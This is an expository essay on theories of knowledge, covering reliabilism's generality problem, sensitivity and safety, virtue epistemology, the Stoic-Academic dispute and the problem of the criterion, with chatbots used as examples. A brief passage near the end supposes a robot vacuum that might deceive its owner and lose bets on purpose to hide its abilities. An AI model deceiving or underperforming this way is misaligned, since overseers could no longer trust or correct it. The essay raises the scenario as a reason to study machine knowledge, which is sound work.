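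Beddor found a counterexample. A visitor to an exhibition sees a red sculpture, and a staff member tells her that it is really white and lit by hidden red lamps. The curator then explains that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit. The visitor now has good reason to trust her eyes again, but she could still use the process of believing the staff member, and it would still remove her belief that the sculpture is red. To get this case right, the rule has to be about the processes she *should* use, which depend on her evidence. Beddor responds by combining reliabilism with a theory of evidence.

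### One answer and three success rates

These arguments assume it is clear which process produced a belief. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argued that reliabilists have no way to say. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this sequence belongs to countless types, such as seeing, identifying a tree and judging by the shape of a leaf. The generality problem is to say which type has to be reliable.

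The same difficulty arises for a chatbot. Suppose a traveller asks which town a little-known temple garden is in, and the chatbot gives the right town. Suppose also that testers have put 10,000 questions to the chatbot, with these invented results:

| Kind of question | Asked | Answered correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Geography | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
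| Little-known gardens | 100 | 60 | 60% |

If justification requires a 90% success rate, the answer is justified when described as an answer about geography, but not when described as an answer about a little-known garden or simply as an answer. All three descriptions are correct, and reliabilism does not determine which one to use.

Choosing the narrowest description would make every true belief justified, even though that description uses the most information about the case. Goldman had already noticed that someone can describe a process so narrowly that it occurs only once. Its success rate is then 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false.

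Even a type with many instances can be too narrow. Conee and Feldman imagine that Smith, who knows about trees, recognises an elm by the tiny notches around the edge of a leaf. Jones counts the same notches, divides by six because six is his "tree number", and concludes that the tree is an elm because he gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If the relevant type includes only judgments that a tree is an elm based on leaves that look exactly like this one, Smith and Jones are both perfectly reliable, because only elms have such leaves, even though only Smith is justified.

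Conee and Feldman therefore asked for a general rule, since choosing a type case by case would only reproduce verdicts people had already reached. The rule also has to match plausible judgments about justification, and it cannot simply sort beliefs by whether they are based on good or bad evidence. They called the prospects of finding such a rule "worse than bleak".

Some reliabilists look for the rule in common sense. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of the problem as an empirical question about how far people agree when they assess reliability. Psychologists have found that people shown a Labrador usually call it a dog, not a Labrador or an animal, and people may likewise choose a middle level of generality when they describe how someone formed a belief. Beddor reports that Jönsson tested this in 2013 with clips from television crime dramas in which a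 character reaches a conclusion. For 12 of 16 questions about how the character came to believe it, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Their ratings of how reliable the processes were also closely matched other participants' ratings of how justified the beliefs were.

This is encouraging for people's beliefs, because everyone has long practice in describing how other people find things out. They may agree less about whether a chatbot remembered where a garden is, worked it out or guessed.

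Lyons instead draws on cognitive science, identifying the process with the algorithm the mind actually carries out, together with whatever affects its operation, such as attention and lighting. For a chatbot, the subject of a question would then matter only if the network handled that subject differently. The number of times a fact appeared in the training text might matter more. Experiments on the network could help to decide which rate is relevant. But Conee and Feldman had objected to earlier proposals of this kind that a single event can fall under several scientific descriptions. Someone who boils a pot of water at sea level is boiling water at that pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid, and none of these descriptions is more real than the others.

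Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem. Anyone who defends a belief by saying they reasoned in a reliable way has to explain why that description of their reasoning is the one that matters. Conee replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013) that one version is specific to process reliabilism.

For practical purposes, a traveller who knows that the garden is obscure should use the 60% figure, while one who doesn't can reasonably use 95%. Since the chatbot gives both travellers the same answer and only their information differs, the sensible choice of rate seems to depend on the evidence of whoever is judging the answer. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain justification by the process alone, without appeal to evidence.

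### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick asked what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which is an abridgement of a text from 1981, replaces justification with two new conditions. A person S knows a statement p if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p,
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p, and
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

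To test conditions 3 and 4, we consider the possible situations in which the "if" part is true, and only those most like the actual one. Condition 3, called sensitivity, rules out knowledge in many Gettier cases. For example, if the driver in the district of facades had not been looking at a real barn, he would probably have been looking at a facade and would still have believed it was a barn.

Condition 4 requires more than a true belief, because the belief must also survive small changes in the circumstances. In an example from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but would have been misled like everyone else if they had glanced at a later edition.

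The conditions must also specify how the person forms the belief. *Nozick's defense of closure* quotes a passage in which a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. Had he been ill, the family would have told her that he was well to spare her feelings, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore compared only situations in which the person uses the same method, which here is looking. This resolves the grandmother case but raises the question of what counts as the same method, which looks much like the generality problem.

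Safety turns the third condition around. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the version that Ernest Sosa published in 1999: if S were to believe that p, p would be true. With B(p) for "S believes that p", ¬ for "not" and □→ for "if this were so, that would be so", the two conditions are:

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

Safety: B(p) □→ p

The two conditions are not equivalent, because statements about what would have happened do not follow the rule in ordinary logic that "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone" can be true while "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false, because Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed away.

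The model's belief about Nvidia's chief executive was neither sensitive nor safe. If Huang had not held the post in December, the most likely reason would have been that the board had gone ahead with its search. The model would still have named him, so its belief was not sensitive. The belief was not safe because the board had ruled out his return only days before reversing itself, so the model could easily have held the same belief when it was false.

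The two conditions give different results for more stable facts. Suppose the same model believes in December that Kōrakuen, the garden in Okayama, still exists. If the garden had ceased to exist, the most likely cause would be a disaster after the training text ended in October, and the model would still believe that it existed. The belief is therefore not sensitive, but it is safe, because old gardens rarely disappear within two months. Safety seems to give the better result here, because a traveller who visited the garden in October and flew home surely knows in December that it still exists, although that belief is not sensitive either. Zalabardo (2016) argues that other cases favour sensitivity, because some beliefs that are safe but not sensitive should not count as knowledge.

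Sensitivity also conflicts with the principle that knowledge is closed under known implication. Roughly, if people know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, they also know the second. Nozick considers his beliefs that he is sitting awake on a chair in Jerusalem and that he is not floating in a tank near the star Alpha Centauri while scientists feed him false experiences. The second obviously follows from the first. If he were not on the chair, he would be standing up or asleep somewhere nearby, and would not believe he was on it. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe he was not in it. By his definition, he therefore knows that he is on the chair, but not that he is outside the tank.

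Nozick accepted this result. He agreed with sceptics that nobody can rule out being in the tank, but thought that people still have their ordinary knowledge. Most philosophers find this unacceptable, because deduction is supposed to extend what people know. Safety avoids the problem. If the world is roughly as people think it is, they are not in a tank in any situation close to the actual one, so their belief that they are not in a tank is safe.

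Safety has its own difficulty with necessary truths, which could not have been false. Suppose a student tosses a coin to choose between 381 and 391 as the product of 17 and 23, and so comes to believe the right answer, 391. That belief is true in every possible situation in which the student holds it, so it is perfectly safe. Sensitivity does no better, since there is no possible situation in which the statement is false. Duncan Pritchard repairs safety, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by also requiring that the same method could not easily have led to a false belief about anything else. The coin could easily have led the student to believe that the product was 381, so the student does not know that it is 391.

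The repaired condition is hard to meet for systems whose answers involve chance. Suppose a chatbot gets the product right in 999 runs out of 1,000. The wrong run may differ from the others only in a random draw, which seems a very small difference. Pritchard allows some errors in fairly similar situations, but none in the situations most like the actual one. On his view the chatbot might never know the product, though a 99.9% success rate would satisfy a reliabilist.

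### Being right through ability

Sosa came to think that the believer's competence matters more than safety. He compared a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because* of the skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain why it hit. He took knowledge to be apt belief, which is true because of the believer's competence.

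The two gusts closely match Huang's resignation and reinstatement. Any skill the model has in drawing on news reports does not explain why its answer was right in December.

Virtue accounts of this kind also address Meno's question of why knowledge is worth more than true opinion. Zagzebski objected that reliability does not explain this, because good coffee tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. But being right through ability is an achievement, and people value achievements more than lucky successes.

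John Greco used the idea to answer the clairvoyance example. He required a belief to come from stable, reliable dispositions that form part of the person's cognitive character and are well integrated with the rest of it. Norman's isolated hunch appears to fail this test. Beddor notes that Norman could instead have a hunch every day, always consistent with what his other senses tell him. His power would then be better integrated, but he would still have no idea why he was right.

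Virtue accounts and safety accounts differ on the barn case. The driver sees a real barn with good eyes in good light, so the belief is plausibly apt even though it could easily have been false. Sosa accepted that people in such surroundings have a basic kind of knowledge, which he called animal knowledge. They lack reflective knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

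Learning from other people raises a harder problem. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor arriving at the station in Chicago asks the first passer-by he meets for directions to the Sears Tower, and the passer-by, who knows the city well, gives perfect directions. The visitor now seems to know where the tower is, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Defenders of the definition can reply that the visitor needed some ability to choose whom to ask and understand the answer. But if that small a contribution is enough, the definition may also count Smith as knowing his lucky conclusion about the ten coins, since he used considerable skill in reasoning to it. The problem is more pressing for a language model, because people wrote nearly everything it learned from.

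Virtue theorists also disagree about whether ability requires a motive. Sosa counts good eyesight as a competence whether or not the person cares about the truth. Zagzebski held in 1996 that intellectual virtues resemble moral ones, so knowledge comes from acts that are motivated by wanting the truth and that reach it because of that motive. If she is right, a language model would need something that amounts to wanting the truth in order to know anything, and training it to please human raters does not obviously give it that motive.

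Ordinary perception counts against the requirement. A bride who badly wants not to know that it is raining on her wedding day knows it as soon as the drops hit her face. Zagzebski allowed that people can gain simple perceptual knowledge by acting as a virtuous person would, without having developed the virtue. But if the requirement is this weak, the motive no longer seems to be what turns true belief into knowledge. A motive may matter more in long inquiries, where someone who does not care about the truth will stop too early.

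### Starting from knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson drew a different lesson from the failed definitions, that knowledge is a basic state of mind and not a compound of belief, truth and something further. He compared it to the colour red. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing anyone can add to being coloured to get red is redness itself. Likewise, whatever a person knows is true and the person believes it, but it does not follow that knowledge is true belief plus an extra ingredient.

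Williamson then used knowledge to explain belief and evidence. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. A person's evidence is everything the person knows, so Smith's false belief that Jones will get the job was never part of his evidence.

One of his arguments is that knowledge explains actions better than true belief does. Suppose a burglar spends all night searching a house for a diamond. If he had only a true belief that the diamond was in the house, that belief might have rested on a false report that it was under the bed, and he would have left after looking there. If he knew the diamond was in the house, he would be more likely to keep searching. Plato made a similar point when he compared true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless they are tied down.

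Williamson gave up on finding a criterion for who knows that does not itself mention knowledge. He kept many claims about what knowledge requires, including a form of safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, but that deciding which cases are similar depends partly on where people are inclined to see knowledge. He accepts this circularity because he uses safety to describe the structure of knowledge, not to test for it. This may not help someone trying to find out whether a language model knows something. It does suggest asking whether knowledge would explain the model's behaviour better than true belief would, for example because the model keeps to the right answer despite attempts to mislead it.

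A deceived thinker poses the hardest problem for accounts that make justification depend on knowledge. Beddor describes Renée, whose experiences all come from an evil demon, though her life seems perfectly normal to her. When she seems to lift a cup of coffee, there is no cup. She does not know that she is holding one, so on this view she is not justified in believing it. (Reliabilists face the same example, because perception is thoroughly unreliable in her world.)

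Williamson replies that Renée has an excuse. A driver doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone breaks the limit even if a faulty speedometer shows 59, but is not to blame. Beddor doubts that this is enough. Renée seems to be doing more than breaking a rule with a good excuse, since it would be strange to advise her to believe there was no coffee, or to have no opinion.

### Conditions the knower need not be able to check

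None of these accounts requires people to be able to tell that they meet the conditions for knowledge. Reliability depends on what the world is like, safety on what could easily have happened, and aptness on what explains the success. People may find these things out, but they can know something without doing so. Goldman himself concluded that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. The motive that Zagzebski requires may be easier to detect by introspection, but reflecting on it does not reveal whether it led to the truth. In Williamson's account, Renée cannot tell that she has less evidence than someone who is really drinking coffee.

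An older tradition, which includes Descartes, explained justification by what people can find in their own minds. Its defenders object that a reliabilist can never tell whether perception is reliable. Beddor answers that people can tell in one sense, because their belief that perception is reliable may itself come from a reliable process. He admits that this would not persuade a sceptic. His answer would not help a traveller who doubts a chatbot either, since the traveller would first have to trust the process behind any belief that the chatbot is reliable.

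## Why no inner mark separates true beliefs from false ones

For more than two centuries, starting around 270 BCE, two schools of philosophers argued about whether people have a truth detector. The Stoics held that some thoughts people get through their senses have a mark that no false thought could have. The Academy, the school Plato had founded, had by then turned to scepticism, and its members replied that any true thought could have a false one exactly like it. By Zagzebski's argument, philosophers must either accept Gettier cases or require something that guarantees truth, and the Stoics wanted that guarantee.

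### Zeno's definition

Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, divided believing into two steps. A person first has an impression, which in an adult is a thought that something is the case, such as that there is an egg on the table. The person then either assents to the impression, accepting it as true, or withholds assent.

Frede (1987), in *Stoics and Skeptics on Clear and Distinct Impressions*, explains why the Stoics thought that a wise person would have no false beliefs. A clever opponent could use even one false belief as a premise to argue the person out of a true one. A person can avoid every false belief without being able to judge every impression, by recognising some impressions that cannot be false and accepting only those and whatever they support. The Stoics believed that nature is providential and had equipped people to do this. They thought people could become wise, but did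 not claim to be wise themselves.

They called the impressions that cannot be false cognitive impressions, and treated them as the criterion of truth, meaning the standard by which people can find out what is true. Shogry (2019), in *The Stoic Appeal to Expertise*, translates the definition they settled on. In slightly freer wording, an impression is cognitive if and only if:

1. it comes from what is the case,
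2. it bears the imprint and seal of what is the case, and
3. no impression just like it could arise from something that is not the case.

On the usual interpretation, the first clause requires the impression to be true, so a real object is not enough. In a fit of madness, Heracles saw his own children and took them for the children of his enemy Eurystheus. His impression was of real children, but his mind had made up whose they were.

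The second clause requires the impression to show its object clearly and in detail, as wax shows the design of a signet ring. A person who sees a friend through thick fog may be right about who it is, but the impression is too blurred to be cognitive.

The third clause rules out even the possibility of a false impression of the same kind. Ancient reports suggest that the Stoics added it after Arcesilaus, who became head of the Academy around 268 BCE, attacked their original, shorter definition. The Stoics thought it only spelled out what the other two clauses already implied. The Academics granted that many impressions are true and clear, but denied that any meets the third clause.

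That clause would provide the guarantee that a truth detector needs. A person must also be able to recognise a truth detector without first establishing the facts, and much of the dispute was about whether anyone could.

### The argument from indistinguishable impressions

Blackson, in *Academic Justifications of Assent*, sets out the Academy's argument in four lines, which come to this:

1. For every true impression, there is a false one that cannot be told apart from it.
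2. If that is so, no impression is cognitive.
3. If no impression is cognitive, people must withhold assent.
4. So people must withhold assent.

The Academics took the second and third premises from the Stoics. One follows from the Stoic definition, and the other from the Stoic view that a wise person never settles for mere opinion. Like Socrates, the Academics argued from what their opponents accepted, so they did not have to believe the conclusion. They had to argue only for the first premise, which they did with examples.

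Suppose someone looks at an egg in good light and forms an impression of that particular egg. By Stoic standards, the impression should be cognitive, because nothing is wrong with the circumstances. While the person looks away, somebody swaps the egg for another that looks just like it. The person looks back and again has the impression that this is the first egg, but now the impression is false. If a false impression can be just like the earlier true one, nothing in the earlier one guaranteed that it was true. The Academics made the same point with identical twins, statues and the imprints of a single ring in wax.

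In dreams and madness, the mind produces the false impression itself, without needing a second object. Someone who dreams of talking to a friend may be just as convinced as someone who is really talking to one. People can usually tell the difference once they wake up, but they need the sign while they are deciding what to believe. The Stoics also believed that the gods send prophetic dreams, so the Academics argued that the gods could send a false impression that nobody could tell from a true one. The Stoics answered that the gods could not do this, and would not choose to if they could.

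The Stoics also insisted that no two impressions are exactly alike. The Roman statesman Cicero, who had studied with Philo of Larissa, the head of the Academy, defended the Academic side in a dialogue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cicero*, he replied that it makes no difference whether two impressions are identical or only indistinguishable to us. This makes the first premise much easier to defend. The impressions of the two eggs may well differ slightly, but a person who cannot detect the difference cannot use it as a sign of truth.

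### The egg farmers of Delos

The Stoics' main reply was that people can learn to detect such differences. In their physics, no two things are exactly alike, so even two eggs or a pair of twins must differ in some way that a trained observer could perceive. Their examples were a mother who could tell her twin sons apart and the poultry farmers of Delos, who could tell which hen had laid an egg by looking at it.

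Shogry explains how training could make this difference. For the Stoics, the mind applies concepts to what the senses deliver as part of perceiving. A visitor to Delos has only the concepts "white" and "egg", which fit both eggs equally well. The farmer might also notice that one egg is freckled or slightly oblong. The visitor's impression does not capture what sets one egg apart from the other, so it is not cognitive, and the visitor should withhold judgement about which egg it is.

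Non-experts can have cognitive impressions too. Shogry imagines a harpsichordist who takes an untrained friend to hear some Bach. Only the harpsichordist can grasp that a passage of counterpoint ends in perfect consonance, but her friend can grasp that music is coming from the stage.

The reply shows that the Academics exaggerated when they treated what fools an amateur as if it would fool everyone. But it falls short of a guarantee, because in the passage from Cicero that Shogry quotes, the farmers could *usually*, not always, tell which hen had laid an egg. There might also be a pair of eggs too similar even for them. And the advice to amateurs is hard to follow, because a visitor who has no idea that a second egg exists sees no reason to withhold judgement. To know that his concepts were good enough for the case in front of him, he would need another sign that he could trust.

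Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, describes the debate between the Stoics and the Academics as a stand-off. The Stoics could consistently reject every case the Academics put to them, because their theory of nature explained why such cases could not arise. So the Academics had not proved that a mark of truth is impossible. But the Stoics had not fulfilled their claim that they could show an open-minded person that their position was true. Someone unsure whether people can recognise the truth would hardly be reassured by a theory of nature that depended on people having recognised it.

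### A mark that nobody has to notice

Frede argues that critics have misunderstood what the mark was supposed to do. On his reading, the Stoics did not expect people to inspect their impressions for it. If they had, they would have faced an infinite regress, because a person who judges that an impression has the mark relies on a further impression, that the mark is there, which would need a guarantee too.

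Frede suggests instead that the mark is a feature that makes the mind react in a distinctive way, whether or not the person is aware of it. People can treat two kinds of thing differently without realising it, or even knowing that there are two kinds. Frede's best evidence is the Stoic account of how children learn. They acquire the concept of a tree from cognitive impressions of trees, without first sorting their impressions into cognitive ones and others. In Cicero's dialogue, the speaker for the Stoics compares assent to a scale that sinks under a weight.

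According to Frede, the way such an impression came about guarantees that it is true. The Stoics listed conditions for seeing that covered the eyes, the object, its position, the way the impression arises and the state of the mind. They thought that when all of these are normal, things are as they appear. This makes the theory resemble reliabilism, since a person could have a cognitive impression without being able to show that it was one. It also weakens the argument from the eggs, because two impressions could affect the mind differently even if the person could not describe any difference between them.

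But people cannot use a mark of this kind as a test. They could take their own assent as the sign of truth if they assented only to cognitive impressions, but the Stoics admitted that people have been corrupted and accept cognitive and non-cognitive impressions rather indiscriminately. Feeling drawn to accept an impression therefore does not show that it is true. Frede adds that people can get better at telling clear impressions from unclear ones, and could in principle become so good at it that they never make a mistake. Until then, their judgements about clarity are as fallible as their other judgements.

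Other scholars think the Stoics did mean a mark that people can notice. *The Stoic cognitive impression and the Academic Aparallaxia Argument*, a Cambridge study of the dispute, notes that the Stoics seem to have agreed that an impression is not cognitive if the person could not tell it from a false one. It concludes that cognitive impressions are clear to a degree that a perceiver can be aware of and that no false impression reaches. This would give the Stoics a truth detector, but the objections from the regress and the eggs would then apply to it. People can be wrong about whether a mark they have to notice is there, and they cannot consult a mark that works unnoticed when they are in doubt.

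### Carneades and the coil of rope

The Stoics replied that the Academy had made life impossible. They held that every action begins with assent, so people who always withheld it would never do anything. Carneades, who was head of the Academy by 155 BCE, answered that people can act on persuasive impressions without any guarantee that they are true.

Cicero's *Academica*, in H. Rackham's 1933 translation, illustrates this with a sea voyage. A wise man who boards a ship does not know that he will arrive. But if he is going only four miles, in calm weather, with a reliable crew and a good helmsman, it will seem probable to him that he will get there safely, and he will go. Cicero adds that the Stoics do the same when they sow a crop or get married. Allen notes that Cicero's Latin word, *probabilis*, means something closer to "worthy of approval", so "probable" does not stand for a credence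 here.

Carneades distinguished three levels of checking, which Allen reconstructs from the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus:

- **Persuasive.** The impression is vivid and seems true. Someone walks into a dark room, sees a coiled shape and thinks it is a snake.
- **Uncontradicted.** The impression also fits with related ones. The shape in the dark room does not move and is the wrong colour, so the person decides that it is a coil of rope. Doctors reason in the same way when they diagnose a fever from the pulse and a flushed face as well as from the heat of the skin.
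- **Tested.** The person also examines the conditions in which the impressions arose, such as the light, the distance, the size of the object, and the state of the observer's eyes and mind. Sextus compares this to the way citizens question each candidate for public office.

How far to go depends on what is at stake. Sextus reports Carneades' comparison with ordinary inquiries, in which people question one witness about a small matter and several about a bigger one, and cross-examine each witness when the matter is more important still. (Sextus gives the last two levels in a different order elsewhere, but Allen argues that this order is the right one.)

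An impression that passes every check can still be false, and checking can also lead someone to reject a true one. In one of Sextus's examples, Menelaus meets his wife Helen in Egypt after the Trojan War. He sees her clearly but refuses to believe it is her, because he thinks the phantom he has been travelling with is Helen. Menelaus is right to compare what he sees with what he already believes, but the comparison misleads him because one of those beliefs is false.

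Antiochus, a philosopher who had left the sceptical Academy and adopted the Stoic view of knowledge, thought the Academy's position was inconsistent. The Academics said that some impressions are false, which implies that they differ from true ones, but also said that false impressions do not differ from true ones. Cicero replied that this would be a good objection if the Academics had abolished truth, but they accepted that some impressions are true and others false. They denied only that people have a mark for telling them apart. A true impression of an egg can look the same as a false one, even though only the true one comes from that egg. Cicero gave a similar answer to critics who asked whether the Academics knew that nothing can be known. He said the Academics found this persuasive, as they did other things.

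Carneades' followers disagreed about what it means to go along with a persuasive impression. Clitomachus held that a wise person acts on it and answers "yes" or "no" to questions without really assenting. Philo thought a wise person may assent, as long as he realises he could be wrong. Philo's view is close to how most people today think of a reasonable belief.

### Descartes' rule

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes looked for a belief that would be true even if a powerful deceiver were trying to mislead him about everything. He found that he could not be wrong in thinking that he existed. The only reason he could find for this certainty was that he perceived its truth clearly and distinctly, so he proposed as a general rule that whatever he perceived in this way was true. To rule out a deceiver, he argued that God exists and would not have given him a mind that goes wrong even when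 he uses it properly.

Antoine Arnauld, one of the first critics of the book, pointed out that this seems circular. Descartes is sure that God exists because he perceives it clearly and distinctly, but he relies on God to be sure that what he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. Descartes answered that he needed God's guarantee only for proofs he remembered having gone through, because he could not doubt a clear and distinct perception while he was attending to it.

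This may be so, but being unable to doubt something does not make it true. The Stoics' sinking scale has the same weakness. Descartes' first example, "I exist", also gives his rule less support than it seems to. It is true whenever somebody thinks it, clearly or not, because there has to be somebody to do the thinking, whereas a clear thought about an egg can be false.

Beliefs about how things seem may be a further exception. A person who thinks "I seem to see something white" can hardly be wrong, even in a dream. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that such beliefs can be certain and that all knowledge of the world rests on them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*. But these beliefs are about the person's own experience, and someone who moves from "I seem to see an egg" to "there is an egg" could again be wrong.

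### The problem of the criterion

A circle like the one Arnauld found threatens any test of truth. Sextus, a sceptic whose school suspended judgement even about whether knowledge is possible, gave the general argument. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, follows it through Sextus's text. The argument starts with two people who perceive the same thing differently. Neither can settle the matter, because each is a party to the dispute, so they need a criterion. But they should not trust a criterion without a proof that it is a good one, or trust that proof without a criterion for telling good proofs from bad.

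Someone might simply assume that a criterion of truth is good, but then it has no justification. They could support it with another criterion, but that one would need support too, and so on without end. Sextus concluded that people should suspend judgement.

Chisholm revived the problem in the 20th century and named it the problem of the criterion. He put it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives a more general version, which asks which statements are true and how we can tell. We seem to need to answer each question before we can answer the other. A shopkeeper testing a forged-banknote detector faces a small version of this problem, since she needs some notes that she already knows are genuine. She can get those from a bank, but nobody has a similar outside source for checking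 all their beliefs at once.

Chisholm thought that there were only three possible responses.

**Starting from a method.** A methodist, in Chisholm's term, first adopts a test for knowledge and then counts as known whatever passes it. His examples included Descartes, as well as Locke and Hume, who relied on sensory experience. Chisholm objected that the choice of test is arbitrary, since the methodist adopts it before having any examples of knowledge to try it on. He also thought the tests philosophers had chosen ruled out far too much. For example, a methodist who accepts only what is absolutely certain must give up nearly every belief about the world outside the mind.

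Chisholm himself chose to start from particular truths, an approach he called particularism. A particularist takes things that people plainly know, such as that they have hands, and works out what those cases have in common. This led Chisholm to the principle that people should trust their senses and memory unless something about the occasion gives them reason not to.

A particularist can also answer sceptical arguments. If an argument leads from plausible premises to the conclusion that nobody knows they have hands, a particularist can reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false. In his teaching notes *Chisholm*, Sider compares this to a well-known algebra trick. It starts from x = y and reaches 2 = 1 by steps that look correct, but one of them divides by x − y, which is zero. Readers can be sure that the proof contains a mistake even if they can't find it.

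The drawback is that a particularist has to assume the starting truths. In his best-known lecture on the subject, Chisholm's only positive argument for his approach was that we do know many things, which is what a sceptic disputes. People may also start from different lists. The Stoics' list would have included the claim that some dreams come from the gods.

A sceptic concludes that neither question has an answer. This conclusion also depends on assumptions, even though it looks cautious, including that nobody can answer either question independently of the other, and that if people cannot answer them independently, they cannot answer them at all. Methodists and particularists deny the first assumption, and a sceptic has no neutral way to prove it to them. Pointing out the problems with the other two positions does not help the sceptic, because scepticism has the same problem.

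Chisholm concluded that the problem has no solution, because every response assumes something that the others deny. He preferred particularism because it at least lets people make progress in working out what knowledge is. Robert Amico objected that this gives methodists and sceptics no independent reason to change their minds. He compared the problem to squaring the circle, and argued that people can stop looking for an answer once they see that they cannot possibly justify one to a sceptic. Sharon Ryan replied that this seems to admit that the sceptic was right.

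### Adjusting beliefs and tests together

Many philosophers think that Chisholm left out a fourth option, which is to start with some beliefs about what is true and some about how to tell, and use each to correct the other. Someone might believe that eyesight is trustworthy and that a stick half under water is straight. The stick looks bent, so one of these beliefs has to change. After feeling along the stick, the person keeps the belief that it is straight and stops trusting eyesight for objects partly under water. Andrew Cling (1994) described this approach, called coherentism, as balancing beliefs against criteria until they all support one another.

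Coherentists accept that the two questions depend on each other, but deny that this makes them unanswerable. However, a set of beliefs can fit together well and still be false. Menelaus's beliefs about his wife presumably agreed with each other before he met the real Helen. Cling later gave up coherentism and took a sceptical view of the problem.

Explanationist replies adjust beliefs in a similar way, but aim for the set that gives the best overall explanation. Paul Moser starts, like Chisholm, from particular judgements, but treats them all as open to revision. This is less dogmatic, though a sceptic will still ask what entitles him to start there. Sosa starts from animal knowledge, which people can have without being able to show that they have it. In his account, people use this knowledge to find out how their faculties work and why they can trust them, and so gain reflective knowledge.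 People with good faculties may well come to understand them this way, but people with bad faculties could go through the same steps and end up just as satisfied.

Nicholas Rescher appeals to practical success. On his account, people try a method, see whether it achieves its purpose, and then check that its success fits with everything else they believe. Amico objects that this makes coherence the real test, which would make Rescher a methodist after all.

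Earl Conee starts from what *seems* true, both about particular matters and about how to judge them, without assuming that any of it is true. He allows that adjusting beliefs from there may end in scepticism. This assumes less than any of the other replies. But the method may end up supporting itself, because one of the things that seem true at the end may be that this is a good way to adjust beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether that is harmless. It is at least weaker support than an independent check would give, just as a witness's own word is weak evidence that the witness is honest.

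### What the loss of a guarantee leaves

The arguments of the Academy and of Sextus support a limited conclusion about beliefs that concern the world outside the believer's mind. Nobody has found an inner sign that both guarantees such a belief is true and can be recognised without relying on other beliefs that may be false. People therefore cannot become certain of such a belief just by examining it, however clear or compelling it seems.

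The lack of such a mark rules out knowledge only if knowledge requires one, which reliabilists and defenders of safety deny. If a Delian farmer has learned to tell his hens' eggs apart, and nobody is swapping them for clever imitations, he may well know which hen laid the egg in his hand. The Academics are right that some possible egg would have fooled him, but whether he knows may depend on how easily or how often such mistakes happen.

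Some beliefs are less doubtful than others, even though no inner mark separates the true ones from the false ones. Cicero's wise man would say that he had no idea whether the number of stars was odd or even, but he would have an answer to questions about his duty and other things he had experience with. Suppose a farmer says which of two hens laid each of 200 eggs and is right 190 times, while a visitor who guesses is right 100 times. Neither has a truth detector, but the farmer's opinion about the next egg is much better evidence than the visitor's.

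Someone has to watch the hens to count the right answers, and a sceptic can ask how that person knows what they saw. A second observer or a closer look might settle that question, but would rely on further beliefs. People can check any one of their beliefs this way, but not all of them at once.

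## Defining knowledge by looking at a physical system

People cannot check all their beliefs from outside their own minds, but an engineer can open up a machine and inspect it. Perhaps we could find out what a machine knows this way, as a mechanic finds out how much fuel is in a tank.

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives a reason to want such a method. Suppose a robot vacuum has learned a great deal about human psychology without anyone intending it to. Its owner might want to switch it off, but asking the vacuum what it knows would not be reliable, because it might understand people well enough to deceive them. Offering it bets, a common way to measure confidence, would not be reliable either, because it could lose on purpose to seem less capable. Flint therefore wanted a definition of knowledge that applies directly to a machine's internal workings.

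Flint used "knowledge" to mean information that is ready to guide action, and conceded that this may stretch the word. This definition fits the owner's worry, but it leaves out belief and justification.

### Information that cannot be false

The philosopher Fred Dretske had already tried to explain knowledge in physical terms. He thought of information as something that exists whether or not anyone interprets it, like tracks in the snow that nobody has seen. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the definition from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

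P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

The vertical bar means "given", and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that a car has petrol only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske defined perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. Someone who believes the friend has arrived because they heard this pattern knows that the friend is there, but someone who would have believed it after any knock does not. Like reliabilism, this account allows that a dog can know things, because it doesn't require the knower to have reasons.

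This definition also avoids Gettier cases. Smith could be justified in believing that Jones would get the job, but he could not have had the information that Jones would get it, because that was false. Similarly, the news reports from October did not make it certain that Huang would be running Nvidia in December.

Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 because any lower threshold has odd results. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a signal makes each of two independent facts 0.91 probable. The signal would carry the information that each is true but not the information that both are, because that is only about 0.83 probable. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold. And a high probability does not seem to be enough for knowledge, since nobody knows before the draw in a fair lottery with a million tickets that a particular ticket will lose.

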